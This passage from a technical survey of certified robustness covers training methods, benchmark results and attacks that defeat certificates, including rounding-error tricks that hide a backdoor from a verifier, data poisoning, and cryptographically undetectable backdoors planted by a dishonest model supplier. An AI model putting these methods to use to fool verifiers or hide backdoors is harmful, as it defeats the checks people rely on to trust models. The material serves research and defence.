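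On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, certified accuracy rose to 32%, from 22% for the best earlier single network. On MNIST at 0.3, with pixel values between 0 and 1, it rose from 81% to 92%. The earlier methods had used tighter bounds than IBP. IBP's bounds are loose on an arbitrary network, but Gowal and colleagues found that training changed the weights until the bounds were nearly exact.

### Convex relaxation and exact search

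The tighter bounds came from convex relaxation. When the input to a ReLU can be negative or positive, its graph has a bend, which makes the exact worst case hard to compute. A relaxation encloses the bent graph in a simple convex shape, such as a triangle, and finds the worst case over that shape. The bound is valid because the shape contains the real graph.

For $h_2$ in the example, whose input $x_1 - x_2$ runs from $-0.2$ to $0.2$, the top side of the triangle is the line $h_2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_2) + 0.1$. Substituting this into the margin gives

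$$h_1 - h_2 \;\ge\; 0.5x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 0.1 \;\ge\; 0.7,$$

which is just enough for the specification that IBP could not certify. The line keeps part of the connection between $h_2$ and the inputs.

Wong and Kolter used a relaxation of this kind, which turns the problem into a linear program. Gowal and colleagues explain that every linear program has a dual problem, and that any valid solution of the dual gives a guaranteed bound on the original. Training therefore doesn't need to find the best dual solution. Raghunathan and colleagues used a semidefinite relaxation, which replaces the exact problem with a convex one over matrices, and trained the network to keep the resulting bound small.

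After training, a verifier can do better by splitting the problem into cases (branch and bound). In the example, if $x_1 \le x_2$, then $h_2$ is zero and the margin is $x_1 + x_2$, which is at least 0.8. Otherwise the margin is $2x_2$, which is also at least 0.8. One split gives the exact answer. But each ReLU that could be on or off may double the number of cases, so 20 of them could produce about a million. Verifiers therefore combine splitting with relaxations that can settle many cases at once. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes a trade-off between bounds, with intervals the fastest and loosest, and linear relaxations slower but tighter.

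### Why tighter bounds can train worse

Training with a tighter bound is often no better than training with a looser one, even though a tighter bound is better for proving something about a finished network. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) retrained the main methods under the same conditions in *CTBENCH*. CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the inner layers and a tighter linear relaxation for the final output, certified 32.6% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, while plain IBP certified 35.3%.

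Training follows the slope of the bound as the weights change, so the bound has to be smooth as well as tight. Mao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that tighter relaxations make the loss rough, discontinuous and sensitive to small changes in the weights. For instance, many linear relaxations bound a ReLU from below by a line of slope 0 or 1, whichever fits the range better. For $h_2$ in the example, the two fit equally well, so a tiny change in one weight could switch the line and make the bound jump, whereas interval bounds have no such switch.

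Whether tighter bounds help in training depends on the radius. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned IBP and CROWN-IBP with an automated search. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP certified 60.9% and IBP 56.0%. The best settings for CROWN-IBP kept more weight on the tighter bound at 2/255 and almost none at 8/255. Tight bounds can be useful in training, but they still seem too hard to optimize at the larger radius.

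### Small boxes, attacks and teachers

Plain IBP makes a network easy to certify by heavily restricting its weights, which lowers accuracy on clean images. Later methods relax this restriction by training on an estimate of the worst case that is no longer a valid bound.

SABR first runs a PGD attack to find an input close to the worst one. It then applies IBP to a small box around that input, inside the original ball, so the intervals have less room to grow. MTL-IBP mixes the loss on the attacked input with the full interval loss:

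$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{PGD}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

The attack gives a value below the true worst-case loss and the intervals give one above it, so $\alpha$ sets a point between them.

The guarantee comes from a verifier that checks the trained network over the whole ball, not from either training loss. Mao and colleagues compared the tightest possible output box with the one IBP computes. They found that, at small radii, the networks with the highest certified accuracy were those on which IBP was least tight, though a branch-and-bound verifier could still certify them.

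Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, a network that has already been adversarially trained (trained on attacked inputs). *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduces CC-Dist, which trains the new network to match the teacher's internal features, including over the ranges that IBP gives for the new network's features. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, which matches the teacher's output probabilities instead and keeps the interval bounds separate. AD-CERT certified more images, while CC-Dist was more accurate on clean ones.

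### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

The theorem behind CLEVER certifies a radius equal to the margin divided by the fastest rate at which the margin can change. CLEVER could only estimate this rate, a Lipschitz constant, for an existing network, but a designer can build a network whose rate has a known limit. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that such a certificate needs only one pass through the network.

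Multiplying the limits for all the layers gives a limit for the whole network, but this product can be far too large, because one layer may stretch an input most in a direction that the next layer shrinks. Designers therefore use orthogonal matrices, which preserve all $L_2$ distances. The matrix in the worked example is $\sqrt 2$ times an orthogonal matrix, and the subtraction $h_1 - h_2$ adds another factor of at most $\sqrt 2$, so the margin changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. The margin starts at 1, which gives a certified $L_2$ radius of 0.5. This bound is exact, since lowering $x_2$ by 0.5 brings the margin to zero.

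Other designs limit the change under $L_\infty$. The most successful, SortNet, certifies 40.4% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, more than any ReLU network trained with the methods above. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this radius.

### Certified and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10

The table gives percentages of test images. All the networks except SortNet have the same seven-layer design, which reaches 91.3% clean accuracy with ordinary training. Kaulen and colleagues list two settings, and the table shows the one that certified more images.

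| Method | Source | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Mao and colleagues | 67.49 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| CROWN-IBP | Mao and colleagues | 67.60 | 57.11 | 48.25 | 32.59 |
| SABR | Mao and colleagues | 77.86 | 63.61 | 52.71 | 35.34 |
| MTL-IBP | Mao and colleagues | 78.82 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 35.41 |
| IBP, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 69.18 | 55.99 | 50.98 | 35.35 |
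| CROWN-IBP, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 76.33 | 60.94 | 52.47 | 34.41 |
| SABR, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 80.15 | 64.44 | 54.93 | 34.96 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 79.87 | 64.54 | 54.18 | 35.27 |
| CC-Dist | De Palma | 81.59 | 64.43 | 55.18 | 35.05 |
| AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| SortNet | Melis and colleagues | 67.72 | 56.94 | 54.84 | 40.39 |

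At 2/255, the newer methods certify about nine points more than IBP and are much more accurate on clean images. But at 8/255, well-tuned IBP is within half a point of the best ReLU network. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled. The higher figure in the previous section, 41.78%, comes from training on extra images from a diffusion model.

Differences of a few tenths of a percentage point between published results mean little. Kaulen and colleagues found that researchers commonly choose their settings based on results on the test images, and they did the same to keep their figures comparable. When they repeated the tuning on separate images, the trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy were almost always worse. Published figures obtained by tuning on the test set are therefore somewhat optimistic, although the certificates for individual images remain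 valid.

Smoothing is competitive with certified training at the smaller radius, 2/255. For a CIFAR-10 image, every $L_\infty$ change of up to 2/255 has an $L_2$ length of at most 0.43. The diffusion classifier from 2024 certified more than 70% of images at an $L_2$ radius of 0.5, so its certificates also hold for these changes, and it beats every network in the table at this radius. However, its certificates depend on sampling, and certified training is ahead at 8/255.

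### The gap between certified and measured robustness

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. Nearly all its entries use adversarial training. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* lists 71.1% as the top accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, but CodeSOTA tracks only three entries, so the current record may be higher. *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website that reproduces part of the leaderboard, gives the same model 93.3% clean accuracy. AD-CERT certifies 35.8% of images at this radius, about half the leading model's accuracy under AutoAttack.

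The two figures measure different things, because 71.1% is an upper limit on the leading model's true robust accuracy and 35.8% is a lower limit on AD-CERT's. In an FAQ hosted by Ecosyste.ms, RobustBench's maintainers invite people to submit better attacks.

But most of the gap has another cause. Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT with its adversarially trained teacher, which has the same seven-layer design:

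| Network, at 8/255 | Clean | Correct under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained teacher | 73.55 | 41.99 | about 0 |
| AD-CERT | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |

AD-CERT's accuracy under attack is within one percentage point of its certified accuracy, so a better verifier could add very little. Certified training itself accounts for about five points of the gap to the leaderboard model, because the AD-CERT network survives fewer attacks than its teacher. The remaining 29 points separate the small teacher from the leaderboard model, which is much larger and was trained with 50 million additional synthetic images. Nobody has shown that certified training can gain as much from size and data. Synthetic images added only 1.4 points when they took the certified record to 41.78%.

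The teacher's certified accuracy of "about 0" is based on only the first 10 images, none of which the verifier could certify within the limit of 1,000 seconds per image. De Palma's test is more convincing because it used 500 images. In that test, an adversarially trained network with 41.6% accuracy under AutoAttack had a certified accuracy of 0.0%. The verifier could not prove the network robust on any of those images in the time allowed, but the network may still be robust on some of them.

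Mao and colleagues found a likely reason why networks trained with IBP are easier to verify. On MNIST, they sampled points near each image and counted the ReLUs that switched on or off. An IBP-trained network had about a third as many as an adversarially trained one. With fewer ReLUs switching, branch and bound has far fewer cases to check, but the network is also less able to vary its response from one input to the next, which may partly explain its lower clean accuracy.

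### The largest models and tasks so far

The largest certified networks are Lipschitz ones. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with 1 and 2 billion parameters on ImageNet. They kept the matrices orthogonal throughout training and replaced convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels, with simple shifts that preserve distance. The larger network reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at an $L_2$ radius of 36/255 (about 0.14). A version trained for a radius of 1.0 reached 22.4% certified accuracy at that radius, whereas smoothing with a diffusion denoiser had reached 54% by 2022. Unlike smoothing, the Lipschitz certificate is deterministic and needs only one pass through the network.

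Certified accuracy was still rising with network width. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, quadrupling the width raised it from 22.9% to 30.0% at radius 1.0. Adding layers beyond 64 gave no further gain.

Under $L_\infty$, certified training results on ImageNet exist only for images reduced to 64×64 pixels and a radius of 1/255. Gowal and colleagues certified 6.1% of these images in 2018, and De Palma certified 14.1% in 2026 with a clean accuracy of 28.6%. Both certified results are far above chance for 1,000 classes, but far too low for practical use.

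Certified training is also used beyond images. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) cites work that uses it to train neural controllers with a proof of Lyapunov stability, meaning that the controlled system stays near its target state after a small disturbance. These methods suit control because engineers can often write the allowed states and required behaviour as inequalities.

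### Why no such guarantee covers a chatbot's answers

Gowal and colleagues write the property to prove as

$$c^{T} z_K + d \le 0 \quad \text{for every } z_0 \in \mathcal{X}(x_0),$$

where $\mathcal{X}(x_0)$ is the set of allowed inputs around an original input $x_0$, and $z_K$ contains the network's output scores. The numbers $c$ and $d$ state the requirement, for example that a wrong class must not score higher than the right one. A guarantee that a chatbot will never give a harmful answer would need both a set of inputs and a requirement of this kind, and nobody has a suitable version of either.

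A norm ball poorly describes what a chatbot's user may do. Someone who wants a harmful answer can rewrite the whole request, translate it or spread it over several messages. Language models turn text into lists of numbers, so a verifier could draw a ball around those numbers, but most points in the ball correspond to no text, and many rewordings of the request lie outside it. A proof could instead cover a fixed list of word substitutions, but an attacker would then use words not on the list.

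The requirement is even harder to specify for a chatbot. The model scores possible next pieces of text, and an answer may contain hundreds of pieces, each depending on those already chosen. Whether the answer is harmful depends on its meaning and on what a reader could do with it, and no simple inequality on the scores can express that. A developer could try to prove that the model's first words will be a refusal, but a model can begin by refusing and then comply. A second network could classify answers as harmful or harmless, and certified training might make its classifications stable, but the proof would not show that they were correct.

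Even with a suitable requirement, the calculation would be very difficult. Most chatbots use attention, in which the network calculates from the input how much each piece of text influences the others. Hu and colleagues left attention out of their design because it has no straightforward Lipschitz bound. Interval bounds would also be harder to use, because they widen at every step and would have to pass through many more layers than in the image classifiers, and through the whole network again for each new piece of text.

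## Experiments that defeat certified models outside their guarantees

An attacker cannot break a correct certificate by searching inside its norm ball. But the certificate protects an image classifier in practice only if the attacker makes small changes, those changes leave the correct label the same, the computer's arithmetic matches the mathematics, and the training data has not been poisoned. Researchers have defeated certified models by violating each of these conditions.

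### Spoofed certificates

A wrong label can also have a large certified radius, so an attacker can mislead a user who treats the radius as evidence that the label is right. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) introduced the Shadow Attack to do this. It searches for an altered image that the model mislabels and also certifies with a large radius. Such an image has to lie well inside the wrong class's region, so the change is larger than the original image's certificate covers. To keep the change inconspicuous, the search penalizes abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, large shifts in overall colour, and changes that affect red, green and blue differently. The resulting change is mostly a smooth pattern of lightening and darkening.

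Ghiasi and colleagues attacked smoothed classifiers by running the search on 400 noisy copies of an image at once, so that the classifier would assign most of them to the wrong class. The less restricted attack succeeded on every image for which the classifier returned a class. The table shows the average certified $L_2$ radius for natural images and for attack images, all of which the classifier mislabelled.

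| Images | Noise $\sigma$ | Natural images | Attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the attack images had larger radii than the genuine ones, so anyone who used the radius to measure trust would have trusted the attack images more. On ImageNet, the spoofed radii were larger only at the lowest noise level, and only slightly. However, the ImageNet attack tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes to save computation, so a full search might do better.

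The attack also worked on networks trained with CROWN-IBP. At a radius of 8/255, about 33% of attack images received a certificate for a wrong label, while the same networks certified the right label for 28% to 29% of natural images. The results at 2/255 are unclear, because the paper's table implies a success rate of 46% to 50% but its text gives roughly 15%.

The proofs and code worked correctly in these experiments. The weakness is the threat model, which leaves out large changes that a viewer might not notice. Ghiasi and colleagues use sample images, rather than a test on viewers, to support their claim that the changes look natural. They also attacked an adversarially trained smoothed classifier. At $\sigma = 0.5$, adversarial training raised the average certified radius for natural images to 0.60, but attack images still averaged 0.65.

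Later methods such as AD-CERT and LipNeXt, both from 2026, still certify norm balls, so an attacker can still make a change larger than the certified radius. A defender could certify a larger ball, but it may then contain images that belong to another class.

### Small changes that alter the correct answer

On MNIST, pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and some defenders have certified networks at an $L_\infty$ radius of 0.4. An attacker with that budget can lighten the black background to 0.4 and darken a white stroke to 0.6, which removes most of the contrast. The attacker can then use the rest of the budget to suggest a different digit. If people read the altered 3 as a 5, a model with a valid certificate must still classify it as a 3.

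Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, made such images in two ways. For each of 100 test digits, a program found the most similar training image of another digit, after small rotations and shifts, and used it to guide the change. One of the researchers altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the distance limit. Forty people then classified a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of people agreed on a new digit. At radius 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% of images and the researcher on 88%. At radius 0.3, the success rates were 21% and 26%.

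They then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. It gave the program's images their original label 96% of the time, which is consistent with its certificate, but its labels matched the human readers' on only 63% of them (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the handmade images its labels matched people's 12% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. The researcher had designed each of those images to change the digit, so 12% is close to the worst case.

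Training for robustness seems to have made this problem worse. At radius 0.4, an undefended network matched people's labels on 51% of the program's images that people read as a new digit, while five robust networks matched them on 8% to 27%. Some of the five were trained for smaller changes or other norms, so their results don't count as breaks of those defences, but they show the same tendency.

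The proof is again correct, but the threat model's radius is too large for the data. A distance measure that placed every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class could avoid this problem, but Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding one is as hard as solving the classification task itself. With such a measure, a computer could classify any image perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example.

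Training on rotated and shifted digits as well as attacked ones (data augmentation) made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

This problem has mostly not affected photographs because their certificates cover smaller changes. Tramèr and colleagues cite studies in which $L_\infty$ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people labelling CIFAR-10 images, and a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain. Work on certified training in 2026 still reports results mainly at 2/255 and 8/255. If researchers certify much larger radii, they will have to check that the labels inside the ball are still correct.

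### Rounding errors in verifiers

A computer keeps only a limited number of digits and rounds away the rest. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. In double-precision arithmetic, $10^{20} + 2020 - 10^{20}$ equals zero when calculated from left to right, because rounding removes the 2020 when it is added to $10^{20}$, but it equals 2020 if the subtraction is done first.

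They used this effect to hide a backdoor from MIPVerify, a verifier that in theory decides exactly whether a network is robust. They gave an MNIST classifier a switch that changes its answer to the next digit whenever the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05. The network and the verifier added the same numbers in different orders, so the switch worked in the network while the verifier calculated that it was always off. An attacker allowed to change each pixel by 0.1 could always trigger the switch, so the true error rate under attack was 100%. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the network without the backdoor.

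In that case the attacker designs the network, as a dishonest supplier might, but Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked networks they had trained in the usual way. They dimmed an image until MIPVerify could only just certify it, found the point in the ball where the network came closest to changing its answer, and tried tiny random changes there until rounding changed the answer. They tested 64 images with five methods of running the network and found a false certificate in 82 of the 320 cases. A fast convolution method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of these.

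The attack in *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) works without a special network or dimmed images. It moves an unaltered MNIST image towards the nearest class boundary, then tries many neighbouring values that differ only in the last digits. The success rates in the table should all be zero, except that smoothing allows a 0.1% chance of a false certificate.

| Certified system | Attack success rate |
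|---|---|
| Linear classifiers, 45 pairs of digits | 0–23.2% |
| β-CROWN verifier, network with one hidden unit | 2.6% |
| Mixed-integer verifier, ordinary small network | 15.8% |
| Smoothing with 100 noisy copies | 0.2–21.1% |
| Smoothing with 10,000 noisy copies | 0.05–4.8% |

Many of these violations are extremely small. For one image with pixel values from 0 to 255, the certified radius was about 333.6, and the successful change was shorter than that only in the 13th decimal place. The software that measured the change also rounded the result. When Jin and colleagues instead used a guaranteed upper limit on the length, their success rate against the linear classifiers fell to at most 0.16%. They did not apply this stricter test to neural networks.

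The smoothing results are weaker evidence of a rounding problem, because the highest success rate fell from 21.1% to 4.8% when the number of noisy copies rose from 100 to 10,000. This suggests that much of the higher rate came from chance variation in the vote. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their attack interacts with the error rate that smoothing permits.

### Rounding errors in smoothing

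Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, found a much larger failure. They wrote a classifier that checks a number's last digits to see whether it could come from adding noise to one particular value, about 0.82. Noisy copies of that value always passed, so smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 around it. But at zero, well inside that radius, fewer than half the noisy copies passed, and the smoothed classifier gave the other answer.

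Cohen and colleagues' proof relies on the overlap between the sets of noisy copies of two nearby images. Rounding restricts each set to certain values that differ slightly between starting images. In an image with thousands of pixel values, the two sets may share almost no points. The votes at one image then provide almost no information about the votes at the other.

Voráček and Hein also constructed a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, which they had sorted into two classes, but every image had an adversarial example within distance 1. They warn that a company could use this method to fake certificates on a test set it already knew. In the ordinary networks they tested, however, correcting the arithmetic made almost no difference to the certificates.

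### Repairs to the arithmetic

In all these cases the theorem is correct, but the code doesn't meet its assumptions. Voráček and Hein repair this for smoothed image classifiers. Their program draws each noisy pixel directly from a list of whole numbers, with probabilities calculated to high precision, so it never adds rounded noise to a pixel. In their example with a single-number input, the repair reduces the certified radius to 0.6, which no longer reaches the point where the classifier gives the other answer. The repair changed certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most 0.4 percentage points.

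When Voráček and Hein used the same noise for every image, their repair added almost no time. Certification took 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 9.82 for the standard method. Reusing noise is reasonable in a benchmark, but a deployed system would be at risk if attackers could learn the noise. With new noise for each image, certification took 31.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 129 seconds on ImageNet, where the standard method took 8.65. Voráček and Hein regard the extra time as an implementation issue.

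Verifiers are harder to repair. Zombori and colleagues randomly changed every weight in a backdoored network by up to one part in a billion, without changing its accuracy. About half of these changes disable the backdoor permanently. In a network where the backdoor still worked, MIPVerify now detected it on 98.3% of test images. They present this as a defence only against their own attack, and expect other numerical attacks to be possible.

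A more general fix is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and always rounds outwards. When Jin and colleagues used it to calculate the certified radii of random linear classifiers, their attack's success rate fell from about 50% to zero. They left its use in neural network verifiers to later work, although some verifiers based on bounds already account for rounding this way. Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius is not enough, because the size of the rounding error depends on the network and the data, and a malicious designer can make it large.

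Even a verifier with sound arithmetic may analyse a different program from the one that runs. Jia and Rinard point out that a faster convolution method or a lower-precision chip can invalidate the proof. On parallel hardware, the order of additions may also vary between runs. A malicious designer can exploit this by building a network that sound verifiers will certify, because it is robust in exact arithmetic, but that switches its answers in one particular deployment. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and internal values to fixed steps, so that rounding can remove every error and the network and verifier agree exactly. Researchers know much less about how to train robust networks of this kind.

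### Poisoned training data

*How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) is about attackers who poison training data to shrink the certified radii of smoothed models. In the worked example for smoothing, a class with 90% of the noisy votes had a radius of 0.64. If poisoning makes the classifier less stable under noise and the class's share drops to 80%, with the rest going to the runner-up, the radius drops to 0.42.

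The smaller certificate is still true. Its threat model covers changes to the input at prediction time but not changes to the training data. A defender who looked only at the certificates would see a less robust model and might not suspect an attack. Backdoors are a separate danger, because a sound certificate rules out any trigger small enough to fit inside the certified ball but does not cover a larger one, such as a sticker over part of the image.

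Defenders have responded by applying smoothing to the training data as well. According to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), they treat training and prediction as one function whose input is the training set. Adding noise to the training set then lets them certify that a prediction would have stayed the same if an attacker had altered a limited amount of the data. Rosenfeld and colleagues used this method against changed labels, and Weber and colleagues used it against backdoors made by altering pixels.

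These certificates cover poisoning, but again only up to a stated size. They can also take a lot of compute, since the direct form of the method trains a new model for each noisy copy of the training set. They don't replace certificates for the input, so a defender who is worried about both attacks has to account for both.

### Certificates that help the attacker

An attacker can also use certificates to search more efficiently. If an image has a certified radius of 0.5, the attacker can skip all changes smaller than that. Once the attacker finds a change that works, the altered image may also have a certified radius. If that radius is 0.2, the attacker can move the image up to 0.2 back towards the original and still get a wrong label, which makes the change smaller and harder to notice.

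*Et Tu Certifications* (2023) introduces an attack that uses certificates to find small adversarial examples. It produced the smallest examples 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the changes to the image by more than 10%. These changes must still be larger than the original image's certified radius, so the attack is consistent with the proof. The advantage is also modest compared with that radius.

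If a defender kept the certified radii secret, an attacker who sees only the model's labels could not use them to guide an attack. Secrecy would do little against an attacker with white-box access, who can run the certification procedure on a copy of the model. Improving the certificates does not stop attackers from using the radii this way, because a radius closer to the true distance to the decision boundary gives a better estimate of how far to change the input.

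## Proofs that limit detection and filtering

A certificate does not cover changes larger than its radius, and most certificates do not cover poisoned training data. A defender can instead try to detect these attacks by rejecting altered inputs, removing poisoned examples, testing a finished model for backdoors or screening prompts. Several theorems limit what detection can achieve when the defender assumes nothing about the attack, even though noticing that something is wrong looks easier than answering correctly under attack.

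### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) defines a detector as a classifier that may also reject an input. A detector is robust on an image $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it classifies $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered image within $\epsilon$ of $x$. The first condition excludes a detector that rejects everything.

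Such a detector is enough to build a classifier that is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$. Given a possibly altered image $\hat x$, the classifier runs the detector and returns the detector's label if there is one. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, the classifier searches the images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for it. If it finds none, it guesses.

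The proof is short. Suppose the detector is robust on $x$, and an attacker moves $x$ to $\hat x$, at most $\epsilon/2$ away. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, its label is correct, because $\hat x$ lies within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If it rejects $\hat x$, the search must find something, because $x$ itself is close enough to $\hat x$ and the detector accepts $x$. The search may find a different image $x'$ first, but the triangle inequality gives

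$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat x) + d(\hat x, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon.$$

The detector accepts $x'$, which is within $\epsilon$ of $x$, so it must label $x'$ correctly. The classifier's robust accuracy at $\epsilon/2$ is therefore at least as high as the detector's at $\epsilon$.

Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. The theorem holds for any distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, but the usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, does not obey it.

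Tramèr also proved a converse, that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ yields a detector robust at $\epsilon$. The detector rejects any input that has a differently classified neighbour within $\epsilon/2$. Its accuracy on clean images may be no higher than the classifier's robust accuracy.

### Checking a detector's claim before attacking it

The classifier in the proof is far too slow to use, because it must search the images within a set distance of its input for one that a neural network accepts, which is an intractable problem. But it needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr cites evidence that a lack of data, rather than computing power, limits robust classifiers. For example, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images but still produces classifiers that make errors on new images.

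This result makes some claims about detectors suspect even before anyone attacks the detectors. If a detector has 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, there must be a slow classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. When Tramèr made the comparison, the best classifiers trained without extra data had about 79% at that radius. Either the detector implies a breakthrough in robust classification, or its designers tested it with attacks that were too weak.

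Tramèr checked 14 published detectors this way, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. Miller and colleagues claimed 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $L_2$ distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Raghuram and colleagues claimed at least 74% on MNIST at a distance of 8.9. That is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often submit a genuine image of the wrong digit, which there would be no reason to reject.

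Most of the 14 teams had tested only fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke several of the detectors with adaptive ones. Reviewers can't use the theorem to show that a claim is false, but they can use it to identify claims that need unusually strong evidence. The threshold for a surprising claim rises as classifiers improve. The leading RobustBench model now has 71.1% accuracy under attack at 8/255, so a claim of about 70% for a detector at 16/255 would no longer be surprising.

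Certified defences achieve similar results in classification and detection when detection is measured at twice the perturbation size. Tramèr compares a classifier with 39% certified accuracy at 4/255 and a detector with 37% at 8/255.

### Backdoors that look like ordinary features

Many poison filters look for training examples that stand out. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue that a backdoor trigger need not stand out, because it can be just like a natural feature of the data. They pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and left the labels unchanged. The trained model then tended to classify other things as cats when they wore hats. An unpoisoned dataset might also contain correctly labelled photographs of cats in hats.

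An attacker may not need to change the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and they cite earlier work in which antlers made a CIFAR-10 classifier more likely to predict "deer". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most injected backdoors have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data.

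Khaddaj and colleagues argue from examples and do not prove a formal theorem of indistinguishability. Their argument is still convincing, because a hat planted by an attacker and one that occurs naturally in the data can differ only in who put them there, which the images do not show. Without further information, a filter has no basis for removing one and keeping the other.

Every filter therefore depends on an assumption, stated or not. Some assume that poisoned examples cluster separately in the network's internal representations. Others assume that the trigger is small, or that poisoned examples do not help the model classify clean ones. Certified defences against poisoning assume that the useful features of the clean data appear in more examples than the attacker can alter. Khaddaj and colleagues doubt that this holds for real data, where many useful features are rare.

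They propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. For a feature $\phi$, let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average score on examples with that feature when exactly $k$ training examples have it. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k).$$

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is stronger, by some margin, than any other feature that appears equally often, when both are measured at a set fraction of their examples. They justify this by the attacker's goal. A successful backdoor makes a model that did not respond to the trigger respond to it as the attacker intends, so the score must rise steeply at some point. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor.

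To measure strength, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10 training set. For each image, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the model's score from which training examples were present. If the assumption holds and the formulas are accurate enough, the poisoned examples are provably the group with the highest estimated strength. Finding this group exactly is NP-hard, so they used an approximate search and removed the most suspicious examples, usually 10% of the data. In eight tests with standard attacks, models classified 11% to 76% of triggered images correctly without the defence and 83% to 85% with it.

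The assumption failed at first in one test, where 5% of the data was poisoned. A model trained on half the data still saw so many poisoned examples that adding one more made no difference, so the backdoor's measured strength was about zero. Training on 30% of the data at a time fixed this. But Khaddaj and colleagues found the cause by examining the examples they had poisoned themselves, which a real defender could not do. An attacker who knew the method might try to plant a backdoor whose measured strength disappears at the fraction the defender uses.

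### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A dishonest company that trains a model for a customer has more control than someone who can only poison data. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues describe a bank that pays such a company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application so that the classifier approves it. The researchers proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the bank may have no feasible way to detect this backdoor.

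Their first construction uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a check to the classifier that reads part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier changes its answer. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. This works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. However, a customer who inspects the weights might notice the signature check.

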